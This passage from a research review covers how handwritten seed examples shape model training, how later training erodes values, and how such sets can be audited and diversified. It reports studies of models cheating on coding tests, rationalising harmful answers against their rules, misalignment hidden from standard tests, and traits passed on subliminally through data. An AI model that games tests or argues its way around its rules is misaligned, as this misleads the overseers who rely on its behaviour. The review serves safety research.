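Training on short answers shortened the model's answers most when the instruction had asked for long ones. If the training answers were a quarter of the length that the original model would have produced under that instruction, the trained model's answers were about half as long as before. If the instruction had asked for answers even shorter than the training examples, the model's answers tended to get longer. The researchers explain that a model learns from the gap between what it would have written and what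 the example contains. When the instruction asks for brevity, a short example is close to what the model would have written anyway, so the model learns little from it.

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea for safety. When training data contains some unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction to behave that way, so that the model learns to do so only when told to. By the same logic, a model might learn more from a demonstration of honesty if the prompt had encouraged it to lie.

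But when Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh tried the method on a safety problem, it made no difference. They gave GPT-4.1 programming tasks in which one of the tests was wrong, so it could pass them all only by cheating. After training on 100 honest solutions, the model cheated much less, whichever instruction had accompanied the solutions. The effect of instructions is therefore well supported for length but not for conduct. Even in the length experiments, instructions that strongly contradicted the training answers made the model less responsive to later requests for long or short replies.

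Asserting a stance may also help more than only describing a scene, though the evidence is weak. In an experiment on two small base models, researchers wrote pairs of short passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature, such as moral vocabulary or hedging. They fine-tuned each model on 100 passages at a time, then compared the probabilities it gave to answers for and against protecting animals. Passages that called rescuing an animal a duty strengthened the preference for protection more than passages that called it a procedure. Hedged claims and concrete physical detail weakened that preference.

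These differences involve more than wording, because calling something a duty makes a claim that describing the procedure doesn't. But the answers in favour of protection were also phrased more assertively than the others, so a model trained on hedged prose might have avoided them because of their grammar. Still, the result suggests that someone who wants a model to hold a value should state it in the example rather than leave the model to infer it from a neutral account.

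### What later training wears away

A seed set usually shapes an early stage of training, and developers then train the model further. Building in good behaviour before a model learns to be an assistant might help it last. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text consisted of stories, articles and other documents about AI systems that behave well under pressure. On multiple-choice questions about such situations, these documents lowered the base model's rate of choosing the bad action from 45% to 9%. After fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for a model without the extra documents.

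The researchers got most of the benefit even when they added the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training (midtraining). But the documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, and the later training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) filled that gap with a model similar to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about badly behaved AI, then gave both the same reasoning training. A small difference remained on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, but neither copy behaved consistently better in realistic conversations and tasks. The early documents' influence faded even though they were the only deliberate push towards good behaviour, since the reasoning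 training included no safety training.

A small number of later examples can also override a large amount of earlier text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a model first on 190 million tokens of documents in which dispatchers follow a charter of rules, mixed with ordinary text, and later on 8,192 example decisions.

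In the first version of the experiment, following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice in every example. When the researchers tested the model on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. In the second version, they replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with cases where the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter 13% of the time. It could still recall the rules, and its stated preference was to follow them rather than make a profit, so a developer who only talked to it would not have noticed the change.

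The 164 examples have more influence than their small share of the data suggests, because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well and so didn't train the model to prefer either. A seed set may have the same weakness if most of its examples would suit several different characters. The few examples that distinguish between those characters would then have most of the influence.

Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on examples of five of the charter's seven rules and tested whether it would follow the other two, which appeared only in the earlier documents. The largest model followed these two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers following the two rules with general descriptions of the rules. Demonstrations therefore helped more than descriptions, at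 least in this invented world.

The harshest test is later training that rewards the opposite of what a model has learned. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, and preferences for America and certain cheeses. They trained it with documents about the rules, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. Then they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

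After 60 steps of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the models taught the constitution. After 120 steps there was little difference between them. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other requests slowed the change, but the rate of harmful answers was still 65%. The delay was about as long in a model taught the constitution without its rule against harm, so it didn't come from that rule.

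The models had retained their rules. In 92% of the harmful answers from models with the constitution, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The same was true of 34% of the original model's harmful answers. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference to these results, although Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the constitution.

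The earlier training survived better in behaviours that the researchers didn't reward. In a second experiment, they rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat. But on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", these models still cheated about half as often as the original model. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted through both experiments, while the preference for America often faded, even when the later training didn't reward the opposite.

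Khursheed and colleagues deliberately made the opposing rewards strong and tested only one small model, so ordinary later training may do less damage. But they used far more training to teach their constitution than a handful of demonstrations would provide. None of these studies follows a small handwritten seed set through a developer's later training, but values taught with so few examples would probably be easier to weaken.

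## How can a seed set be audited?

Auditing a seed set takes experiments as well as reading. One person can read a few pages of seeds in an afternoon, but a careful reader would probably have approved the balanced economics answers that moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The table lists four tests, with the most technical last.

| Test | What it can find | Cost | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record each seed's origin and implications | Wrong facts, stray habits, gaps in coverage, text from a language model | Hours of reading | Well for visible faults, but reading misses hidden traits |
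| Remove, swap, reorder or reword seeds | Which seeds a behaviour depends on | About a thousand answers per version, plus new training runs if the seeds are for training | Gives direct evidence if the samples are large enough |
| Prompt the untuned model with a few seeds | The likely direction of training's effects | About a thousand answers and no training | Predicts some effects and misses others |
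| Trace behaviour back to training examples | The examples most responsible for it | Access to the weights and a calculation for every example | Works for plainly bad examples, unreliable for wording |

### Recording where each seed came from

The record for each seed should give its author, date, purpose and intended model, and identify any part that a language model drafted or reworded. It should also list what the seed implies beyond its purpose. For Self-Align's demonstration about the president in 2025, the purpose might be "admit ignorance of future events", and the list would include a knowledge cut-off of September 2021 and a stock phrase for changing the subject. Having to list that date separately would have given the writer a good reason to check it against LLaMA's training data.

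A seed set can imply things that no single seed does. For example, all three of URIAL's answers open with a greeting, and none of its demonstrations continues to a second question. The record should therefore include any feature that every seed shares and any kind of request that no seed covers. The evidence for this step is examples like these, not a controlled trial.

### Traits that reading cannot find

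In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait, then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists. The trained model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The researchers called this subliminal learning, because the data passed on a preference that wasn't visible in the text.

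*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether training on ordinary prose can pass on a model's preference. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and software discarded any that contained words linked to the animal. The researchers then fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Compared with training on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction, this raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1. The effects were small for wolves and elephants, and unclear for owls.

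The trait carried over even when the original sentences contradicted it. When a dolphin-loving model paraphrased insults about dolphins, training on the paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. A person reading that data would have expected the preference to fall, or not to change.

The effect varies a lot between tasks. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of training data. In that paper, summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost completely but did not transmit a preference for giraffes at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. That would make the effect less general than it first appeared, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1, which produced some of the clearest results.

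Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation. Let s be a system prompt that describes a trait, x a request and y an answer. The answer's score is

Δ(x, y) = log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

The score is positive if the trait makes the answer more probable. Most answers have little to do with any given trait, so their scores are close to zero. But fine-tuning uses all the examples together, so thousands of small positive scores can add up to a large effect. To test this, the researchers took ordinary preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one, and selected the pairs in which the trait most favoured the better answer. Training on one selection led models to answer in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. The selections also worked on other model families. In lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in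 Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) conclude that an audit must consider the examples' combined effect as well as each example separately.

With only a dozen handwritten demonstrations, the scores can add up to a strong effect only if some of them are high, and a reader is more likely to notice those answers. The greater danger is in the thousands of answers that a model generates from the seeds. Self-Align trained LLaMA on LLaMA's own answers, and the evidence for subliminal learning is strongest when the model that writes the answers matches the one trained on them. An unintended trait in the prompt could therefore have reached the weights through answers that didn't show it, although nobody has tested this for Self-Align.

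Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where the data came from and testing the model that wrote it, neither of which depends on reading the data. The record should therefore note any help from a language model. A third safeguard is SALVE, a program from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that searches for a system prompt that accounts for a whole dataset. It detected hidden flattery and misalignment in specially selected preference data, and almost always gave scores near zero on randomly selected data. Those datasets were much larger than a seed set, so SALVE is better suited to the generated data.

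### Removing, swapping and rewording seeds

A removal test shows what a seed contributes. Zhao and colleagues ran one on URIAL's three demonstrations, testing all eight subsets with and without the written rules, 16 prompts in all. Adding demonstrations raised the MT-Bench score for first answers by about half a point in total, while the rules made no clear difference.

Small gaps between subsets mean little here, because GPT-4's scores as judge varied slightly even when the prompt stayed the same.

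Testing every subset makes it possible to calculate the average effect of each demonstration. If v(S) is the score with subset S, the effect of demonstration i is

effect of i = average over S of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs through the four subsets of the other two demonstrations. Removing one demonstration at a time from the full prompt measures only one of these four differences, which can be misleading when two parts of a prompt do the same job. Huang and colleagues' safety scores for Llama-2-70B are an example. The full prompt scored 5.00, and the score was still 4.97 without the system prompt and 4.43 without the examples. With both removed, it was 1.74. An auditor who removed only one part at a time would have underestimated both. The same scores show why Zhao and colleagues' result for the rules applies to ordinary requests and may not apply to refusals.

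The number of subsets doubles with every added seed, so five demonstrations have 32 and Self-Instruct's 175 tasks have far too many to test. A developer with a larger set can instead remove seeds in groups, such as everything by one author or every refusal. If the seeds generate training data, each version of the set needs new data and a new training run, so it makes sense to try the removals in a prompt first.

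Replacing a seed with another that serves the same purpose tests whether the particular example matters. Reordering the seeds tests whether their sequence affects the result. Rewording a seed while keeping its content tests whether the phrasing matters. It is better for a person to do the rewording, because Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases passed every check on their meaning and still carried a preference.

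These comparisons should cover more than average quality. Earlier findings suggest measuring:

- refusals of plainly harmful requests, borderline requests and harmless requests that sound harmful, with a separate count for each
- opinions and values on subjects that no seed covers
- how firmly the model corrects a user with a dangerous belief
- conduct in follow-up questions and in other languages
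- claims about dates, and about the model itself
- length, greetings and phrases copied from the seeds.

For refusals, the auditor should count how many requests went from refused to answered and how many went from answered to refused, because the total number of refusals can stay the same even when the model treats individual requests differently. If the model's tokens are sampled at random, some answers will change anyway, so the auditor should also run the same version twice to measure how much change is normal.

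### How many answers does a comparison need?

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are bad with one version of the seed set and 4% with another. Small tests will often miss this difference, even though one version is twice as bad as the other. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each version is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. At 5% significance, z_α is 1.96, so two equally good versions would appear to differ one time in 20. At 80% power, z_β is 0.84, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The squared term is 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.058 and the denominator is 0.0004. The result is about 1,140 answers per version, or roughly 18,000 for 16 prompts like Zhao and colleagues'.

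Detecting rarer faults takes larger samples. Distinguishing a fault rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,320 answers per version, while distinguishing 2% from 10% takes about 135. Lin and colleagues' safety test used 200 harmful requests. With that many, a rate of 2% would have to rise to about 8% before the test could reliably detect the change.

The formula assumes independent answers, but repeated answers to one question are not independent. In Graham and colleagues' test of eight open questions, asked 20 times each, the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time. The rate was 70% for answers about Jewish people and 0% for answers about gay marriage. If the 160 answers had been independent, the 95% interval would have run from about 21% to 34%. Allowing for the differences between questions, it ran from 7% to 48%. About 18 independent answers would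 have given an equally wide interval, so an auditor should test many different requests rather than repeat a few.

Giving every version the same requests also helps. Gisler and colleagues calculated the difference between two models on each question and averaged those differences, so anything about a question that affected both models equally cancelled out.

If the versions are equally good, an audit that tests 20 behaviours at a 5% threshold will still produce one false alarm on average. Dividing the threshold by 20 is a simple precaution, but it raises the sample size needed in the first example from 1,140 to about 2,170. If the seeds are for training, each version also needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

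### Trying the seeds in a prompt before training

A developer can get an idea of what training on a seed set would do by putting a few of the seeds in the untuned model's prompt. Graham and colleagues used this method as a few-shot baseline, and it predicted some of the political shifts from fine-tuning but missed others. They also tested it on two datasets from other researchers.

In one of these, Chua and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short answers in which the model claims to be conscious, mixed with general instruction data. The fine-tuned model expressed related attitudes, such as a wish for more power. Graham and colleagues put ten of the consciousness answers in the original model's prompt and measured the same 20 attitudes. The table shows the percentage of the time each model expressed some of these attitudes.

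| Attitude | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement is good overall | 94 | 50 |
| It deserves moral consideration | 63 | 90 |
| It wants more power | 51 | 87 |
| It objects to training on false documents | 55 | 20 |
| It is sad when a conversation ends | 24 | 2 |
| Average of all 20 | 31.5 | 27.4 |

The averages are close partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. The two models differed by an average of 14 points per attitude. The preview was still much better than telling GPT-4.1 to pretend to be conscious, which gave an average of 82.3%. The preview can therefore suggest which attitudes training will encourage, but it predicts the strength of each one poorly.

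The other check used Betley and colleagues' insecure code. On a scale where lower scores mean more misalignment, the fine-tuned model averaged 87.8 over eight questions and the prompted model 94.2. Well over half of the gap came from a question about the model's wish, on which the fine-tuned model scored 66 and the prompted model 98. Graham and colleagues think the preview was right not to reproduce the effect, because prompting can't override the model's safety training. For an auditor, however, this is a miss, because a developer who relied on the preview would have approved the insecure code.

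The preview also predicted the effects of tone poorly. Training on accurate food-safety answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine moved GPT-4.1 towards pseudoscience by 0.48 on new food-safety questions, but five examples in the prompt moved it by only 0.10. For the snobbish music answers, the preview predicted a political shift in the wrong direction, although the effect of training was weak.

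All of these checks used GPT-4.1, a trained assistant. The preview may work better on a base model, which has no safety training to counteract the examples, but nobody has tested this. With either kind of model, a bad result is more informative than a clean one. If five seeds in a prompt make a model gentler with dangerous beliefs, the developer has good reason to revise the seeds before training. A clean result shows only that those seeds didn't have a large effect, in that prompt, on the behaviours tested.

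A model can pass every test after training and still give bad answers. If none of n independent answers is bad, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,140 answers, that is about 2,600 in a million. The test may also lack the cue that triggers the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Models treated this way could behave well in standard tests but give a wide range of harmful answers when the prompt contained cues from their training. An auditor should therefore include some requests that share the seeds' layout, subject and instructions.

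### Tracing behaviour back to examples

When a trained model behaves badly, a developer may want to know which examples are responsible. Leaving out each example in turn and retraining would answer the question, but it would take too long for a large dataset. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. If φ measures how strongly the model shows a behaviour, the influence of training example z is

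influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last term, the gradient of the training loss, shows how the example pushes on the model's weights. H describes how those gradients change as the weights change, and multiplying by its inverse turns that push into an estimated change in the weights. The first term shows how much that change would strengthen the behaviour.

The standard method bases φ on one particular answer, so it often finds examples that merely share that answer's words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The standard method linked it to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. The paper's method replaces φ with the strength of a concept inside the model, such as "evil", represented as a vector much like those in activation steering. This method linked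 the same answer to examples about criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: offensive opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained the model. The concept-based method gave the best results on all four. The model scored about 1 out of 100 for evil when trained on the whole insecure-code dataset, and about 10 when trained on only the most influential examples. A few examples can therefore have most of the effect even when the dataset looks harmless on average.

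The full calculation took about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to estimate H. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the concept took 57 seconds. It worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions but sometimes failed on the mathematical mistakes. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because a seed's effects are hardest to foresee on subjects far from its own.

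Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a large collection of human-written conversations. Training a base model, Qwen2-7B, on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. When they used the shortcut to keep only the safest 5%, the model still scored 67 on the test, and its evil score was 0.8. This was the best of many combinations they tried, so some of the advantage may be luck.

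These methods are less reliable when the cause is hidden. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) used influence estimates to find the number lists behind a model's preference for an animal. For a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, the top-ranked 30% of the lists reproduced the full effect. The ranking was less accurate for elephants, and in Olmo-3-7B, ranking whole lists hardly worked except for dogs. Estimates for individual tokens were more consistent. The researchers found no explanation for the differences, so a developer would have to recheck the method for each model and behaviour.

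Influence estimates may be least useful for judging wording. Researchers comparing passages about animal welfare first tried to estimate each passage's influence. As they increased the data from 100 pairs to 1,000, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones switched direction between versions of the dataset. The check on the estimates also gave unstable results when repeated with different random settings. They think that two passages differing in one feature push the weights in almost the same direction, so random variation in training hides the difference. The same method had worked in earlier comparisons of passages on different subjects. A developer will probably have to change a phrase and retrain the model to find out whether the phrase matters.

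When seeds are used to generate the training data, influence estimates trace a model's behaviour to the generated answers, not to the seeds behind them. A log of which seeds were in each prompt could link those answers to their seeds. Self-Instruct drew six handwritten instructions at random for every prompt, so each of the 175 appeared in about 3% of prompts. With a log, a developer could compare the data from prompts with and without a given seed, as in a randomised experiment, with almost no extra work. The same log wouldn't help with Self-Align's five demonstrations, because every prompt contained all of them.

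## How can a seed set be diversified, and does it help?

If an audit finds that a seed set covers too few kinds of request or repeats one writer's habits, the obvious remedy is to add more varied seeds. Seeds can vary in subject, wording, the situation they describe, and whose judgement they express. The table shows variations of each kind on URIAL's request about torturing a friend who stole money.

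| What changes | New seed | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How can I secretly read my ex-partner's messages? (refuse) | The model refuses invasions of privacy as well as violence |
| Wording | My mate nicked my savings. What would hurt him most? (refuse) | The refusal doesn't depend on the word "torture" |
| Situation | My friend stole my money. How do I take him to court? (help) | A grievance alone is no reason to refuse |
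| Situation, with a conflict | In my novel, a woman tortures a friend who robbed her. How does she justify it to herself? (help) | Fiction can deal with cruelty |
| People | The original request, answered by a mediator who suggests a repayment plan | There are other decent ways to refuse |

Rewording the examples mainly stops a model from treating an incidental feature, such as the greeting in all of URIAL's answers, as part of the task. But a paraphrase by the same author keeps that author's view of what to refuse. The request about going to court shows more about that view, because it shares most of its facts with the original but needs the opposite response.

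Some evidence suggests that varying the situations in the examples changes a model's behaviour. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Researchers attached a range of user opinions to simple questions with known answers, so that a model could learn that the truth of a statement doesn't depend on what the user thinks.

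### Sampling evenly across subjects

Most technical methods vary the subjects of requests. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) started with 5,000 seed prompts. They showed three to five at a time to Llama 3 8B, a base model, and had it write another, until they had 100 million different prompts. Many were common requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle, but few were long or specialised, such as a medical question with detailed symptoms and laboratory results.

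To correct this, the researchers sorted the prompts into a million clusters, using the base model's internal representation of each prompt. For each round of training they picked 50,000 clusters and drew one unused prompt from each. If cluster j contains n_j of the N prompts, and there are C clusters, the probability that a single draw comes from cluster j is

random sampling: n_j / N  balanced sampling: 1 / C

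Suppose one cluster contains 10,000 holiday plans and another contains ten questions about laboratory results. Random sampling would draw from the first a thousand times as often as from the second, while balanced sampling would draw from both equally.

The model trained on balanced prompts averaged 7.89 on five tests of an assistant's answers, compared with 7.79 for the model trained on random prompts. The largest gain was on MT-Bench, from 7.23 to 7.47. The 0.10 difference in averages may matter more than it seems, because the main model scored 7.78 after its first round of training and 7.89 after its second. If this comparison comes from the second round, training on random prompts in that round barely raised the score. Yasunaga and colleagues leave safety to future work.

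The number of different seeds also matters. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) generated mathematics problems from between 0.1% and 10% of GSM8K's training problems (roughly seven to 750) and fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the results. Performance correlated with the diversity of the data.

Showing the generating model more examples at once is less reliable. In *SynAE* (2026), data generated with more examples in the prompt shared more vocabulary with real data, but its overall quality did not necessarily improve. Asking for more outputs at once worked better in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). Requesting twenty samples per prompt instead of one made the data 22% to 28% less repetitive and improved classifiers trained on it to categorise written requirements. Only this second finding extends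 to models trained on the data, and classifiers are far simpler than assistants.

### Careful or random seeds?

Seeds chosen at random are usually more varied than carefully selected ones, but some will be poor. *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in programming. The base model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, read a piece of existing code, listed the concepts in it, wrote a new task using those concepts, and solved the task. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on solutions that passed tests the model had also written.

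The fine-tuned model solved 65.2% of the 164 problems on HumanEval+, a programming test, when the seeds came from a filtered collection of well-documented functions. With random pieces of code as seeds it solved 64.0%, a difference of two problems. Wei and colleagues say that the random seeds led to more diverse but less coherent concepts. When the model wrote tasks directly from the filtered functions, without listing concepts first, it solved 59.8%, so listing concepts raised the score more than filtering the seeds did.

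Software can check a program by running it, but it can't test advice to an angry friend that way. Poor seeds might therefore do more damage in an assistant's training data than they did here.

Havrilla and colleagues find that quality helps most on tasks like those in the training data, diversity helps most on unfamiliar tasks, and the two often conflict. In one experiment they describe, more diverse training data left average scores on familiar tests unchanged but improved answers to the hardest questions. Unfamiliar and difficult requests matter most for refusals, so average scores may understate the value of diversity.

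A developer can also get variety from one model and quality from another. In *BARE* (2025), base models generated more diverse but lower-quality data than trained assistants. Combining the two produced better training data for school mathematics than using either alone.

### Prompts without handwritten seeds

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ICON²*, had models generate requests without any seeds. An assistant model is trained on conversations in a fixed layout, with a place for the user's message. The researchers gave the models only the part of the layout that comes before that message, so the most likely continuation was something a user might ask. They collected a million requests this way.

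To compare sources, they took 20,000 random requests from each, generated a better and a worse answer to each request, and used the pairs for preference training on Llama 3 8B. After adjusting for answer length, the model trained on the seedless requests won 17.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 12.8% for the model trained on manually collected requests and 11.1% for the one trained on requests from Self-Instruct.

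This is an effect on a trained model, but diversity may not be the cause. Chen and colleagues credit both the absence of seeds and the strength of the model that wrote the requests, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The method also doesn't remove human influence. The requests reflect whatever the assistant's developer trained it on, which outsiders usually can't inspect. The researchers also steered the answers with contrasting system prompts they wrote about honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness.

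Base models can generate preferences too. In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) had a base model describe a helpful agent and a harmful one for each question, then answer as both. They discarded pairs of answers that were too similar and used the rest to steer the model's internal state. In 87.5% of the settings tested, the steered model won more comparisons with the original than it lost. The only handwritten parts were the questions, taken from existing collections, and fixed prompt templates.

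### Why generated data becomes less varied

Variety can decline during a single run of data generation. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes this to a lack of memory between batches. Without access to its earlier output, a model keeps returning to its most probable ideas over hundreds of batches. Raising the temperature varies the wording much more than the ideas.

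*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports that diversity and quality both fall over repeated rounds in which a model trains on generated text and then generates the next model's training data. For some datasets, the decline was steeper when the original human text was of low quality. Adding human text may help less than its share of the data suggests. In the paper's toy model, generated text fits what a language model already expects, so the language model learns from it more readily. When human and generated text are mixed equally, it learns little from the human half. These findings are about the text that models produce and don't show what happens to refusals.

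Self-Align's last stage was a short chain of this kind, since its training answers came from a model that had itself trained on generated answers. A longer chain need not make the model worse, as ALMA's average score rose from 7.78 to 8.34 over ten rounds. In every round, Yasunaga and colleagues restarted from the base model, kept the original seed examples and used new prompts. They also drew answers from both early and latest versions of the model. When they used only the latest version, the model made up more facts and did worse on science questions.

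### From 185 principles to 14

A long list of principles can contain many that have the same effect. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles from earlier AI research, public suggestions and psychology, and rewrote each in the form "Choose the response that…". They gave Llama-3-8B one principle at a time and had it choose between two answers in each of 1,800 conversations. Its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Positive wording raised the odds of a match by 27%, which would turn a 55% chance into about 61%.

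The researchers then drew a graph that linked principles whose choices tended to agree. They removed principles that were redundant, had weak links to the rest, or moved between groups when the analysis was repeated on resampled data. This left 14. The method measures diversity by the answers the principles pick, because two principles that always pick the same answers provide the same training, however different their wording.

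Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on 15 that the same method selected from those 58, but none on the 14 mentioned earlier.

| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
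| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| School mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Removing 43 principles did no obvious harm. There was only one model of each kind, so the small differences between the two may be due to chance, but both were clearly safer than the starting model.

However, the models did not follow all their principles. Llama-3-8B also judged whether each trained model's answers fitted a principle better than the starting model's did. Averaged over the 58 principles, the trained models won only about 46% of these comparisons. The model with 15 principles won 63% on avoiding aggression and 63% on caution about medical advice. It won only 24% on putting humanity first, 25% on universal equality and 21% on ethical sensitivity, although all three were among its 15 principles.

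Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models follow specific prohibitions better than positive, abstract aims. The pattern isn't perfect, since the ethical sensitivity principle was worded negatively. The judge was also weak, agreeing only modestly with people. Still, a developer can't assume that adding a principle will produce the behaviour it describes.

### Principles from people's reasons

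A developer can also widen the range of people whose views the principles express. One way is to infer principles from the answers people prefer, but the same preference can have several explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The person comparing two replies chose one because the other's request to rephrase "in English" seemed dismissive. The chosen reply was also longer and named the unfamiliar words, so a model might infer instead that people like detail.

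Bell and colleagues used people's written reasons for their preferences, along with survey answers about how AI should behave in general. A language model turned both into short principles, software grouped similar ones, and the researchers selected five from each source. For comparison, they derived ten principles from preferences alone.

Of 51 people who saw both lists of principles, 41 preferred the grounded list for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the US. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no significant preference for those on either list. People may therefore judge a set by what it covers as a whole, which ratings of single principles can't measure.

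The researchers also trained a separate copy of a base model, Mistral-7B, on each list. The two trained models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and social bias. But when given 100 harmful prompts, the model trained on the grounded list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model.

This effect on behaviour was measured, but the written reasons may not have caused it. Safety came up in 2.5% of the comments on preferences and 10.7% of the survey answers, while fairness came up in 0.7% of the comments and 11.5% of the answers. The general survey may have caused the effect by raising subjects that seldom come up in ordinary conversations. Bell and colleagues describe their principles as candidates that the people concerned should still discuss and approve.

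### Examples for different groups

A single list can't represent groups that disagree. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, inferred separate examples for 13 countries, three US political affiliations and four preferred styles of answer. They gave a base model questions with possible answers and searched for the set of labels that best predicted one another. The main part of the score is

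coherence = Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled questions)

where x_i is a question and y_i is the label for the group's answer. The score is high when each label is what the model would expect from the others. No person from the group supplies any labels.

The researchers put the inferred examples in the prompt of a trained assistant, Llama 3.1 70B, and tested whether it could predict the group's majority answer to new questions. It was right 71.7% of the time for countries with inferred labels and 71.2% with labels from real survey results. For political affiliations, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When the assistant wrote its own answers to political questions, inferred examples worked almost as well as human-labelled ones.

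Examples helped a good deal for Turkey and Jordan, but not significantly for Nigeria, Russia or political independents, and results for Brazil got worse. For the three countries with the lowest scores, Mahbub and colleagues added four human labels each, on the questions where the method was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they labelled random questions instead. A few human labels may therefore help most where the model's knowledge of a group is weakest. These tests measure how well a model represents a group's majority, so they don't show how it treats people who disagree with their own group.

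### When varied seeds conflict

Mahbub and colleagues also tested the effect of contradictory examples. They made the inferred labels inconsistent with one another while keeping the same share correct. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys, and for countries it was no better than with no examples.

Adding seeds from people who disagree could therefore weaken all of them. But the inconsistent labels came from random changes, while real disagreements usually have a pattern. A set with several coherent points of view might work better, especially if each example is marked with whose view it represents, but this experiment didn't test that.

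*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording disagreement instead of averaging it away. Citizens would suggest and challenge provisions of a national AI constitution, and a committee would revise it repeatedly. Each provision would be marked as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include both the majority's and the minority's wording.

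Beltoft and colleagues tested this only in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. The process reliably kept harmful provisions rare until more than 55% of citizens were trying to add them. But the simulation assumed that every developer was honest. When at least three quarters of citizens acted in bad faith and no developers sat on the committee, almost every adopted provision was harmful. They did not train a model, and they leave open whether a model should follow the majority's wording on a contested provision, present several views, or defer to a person.

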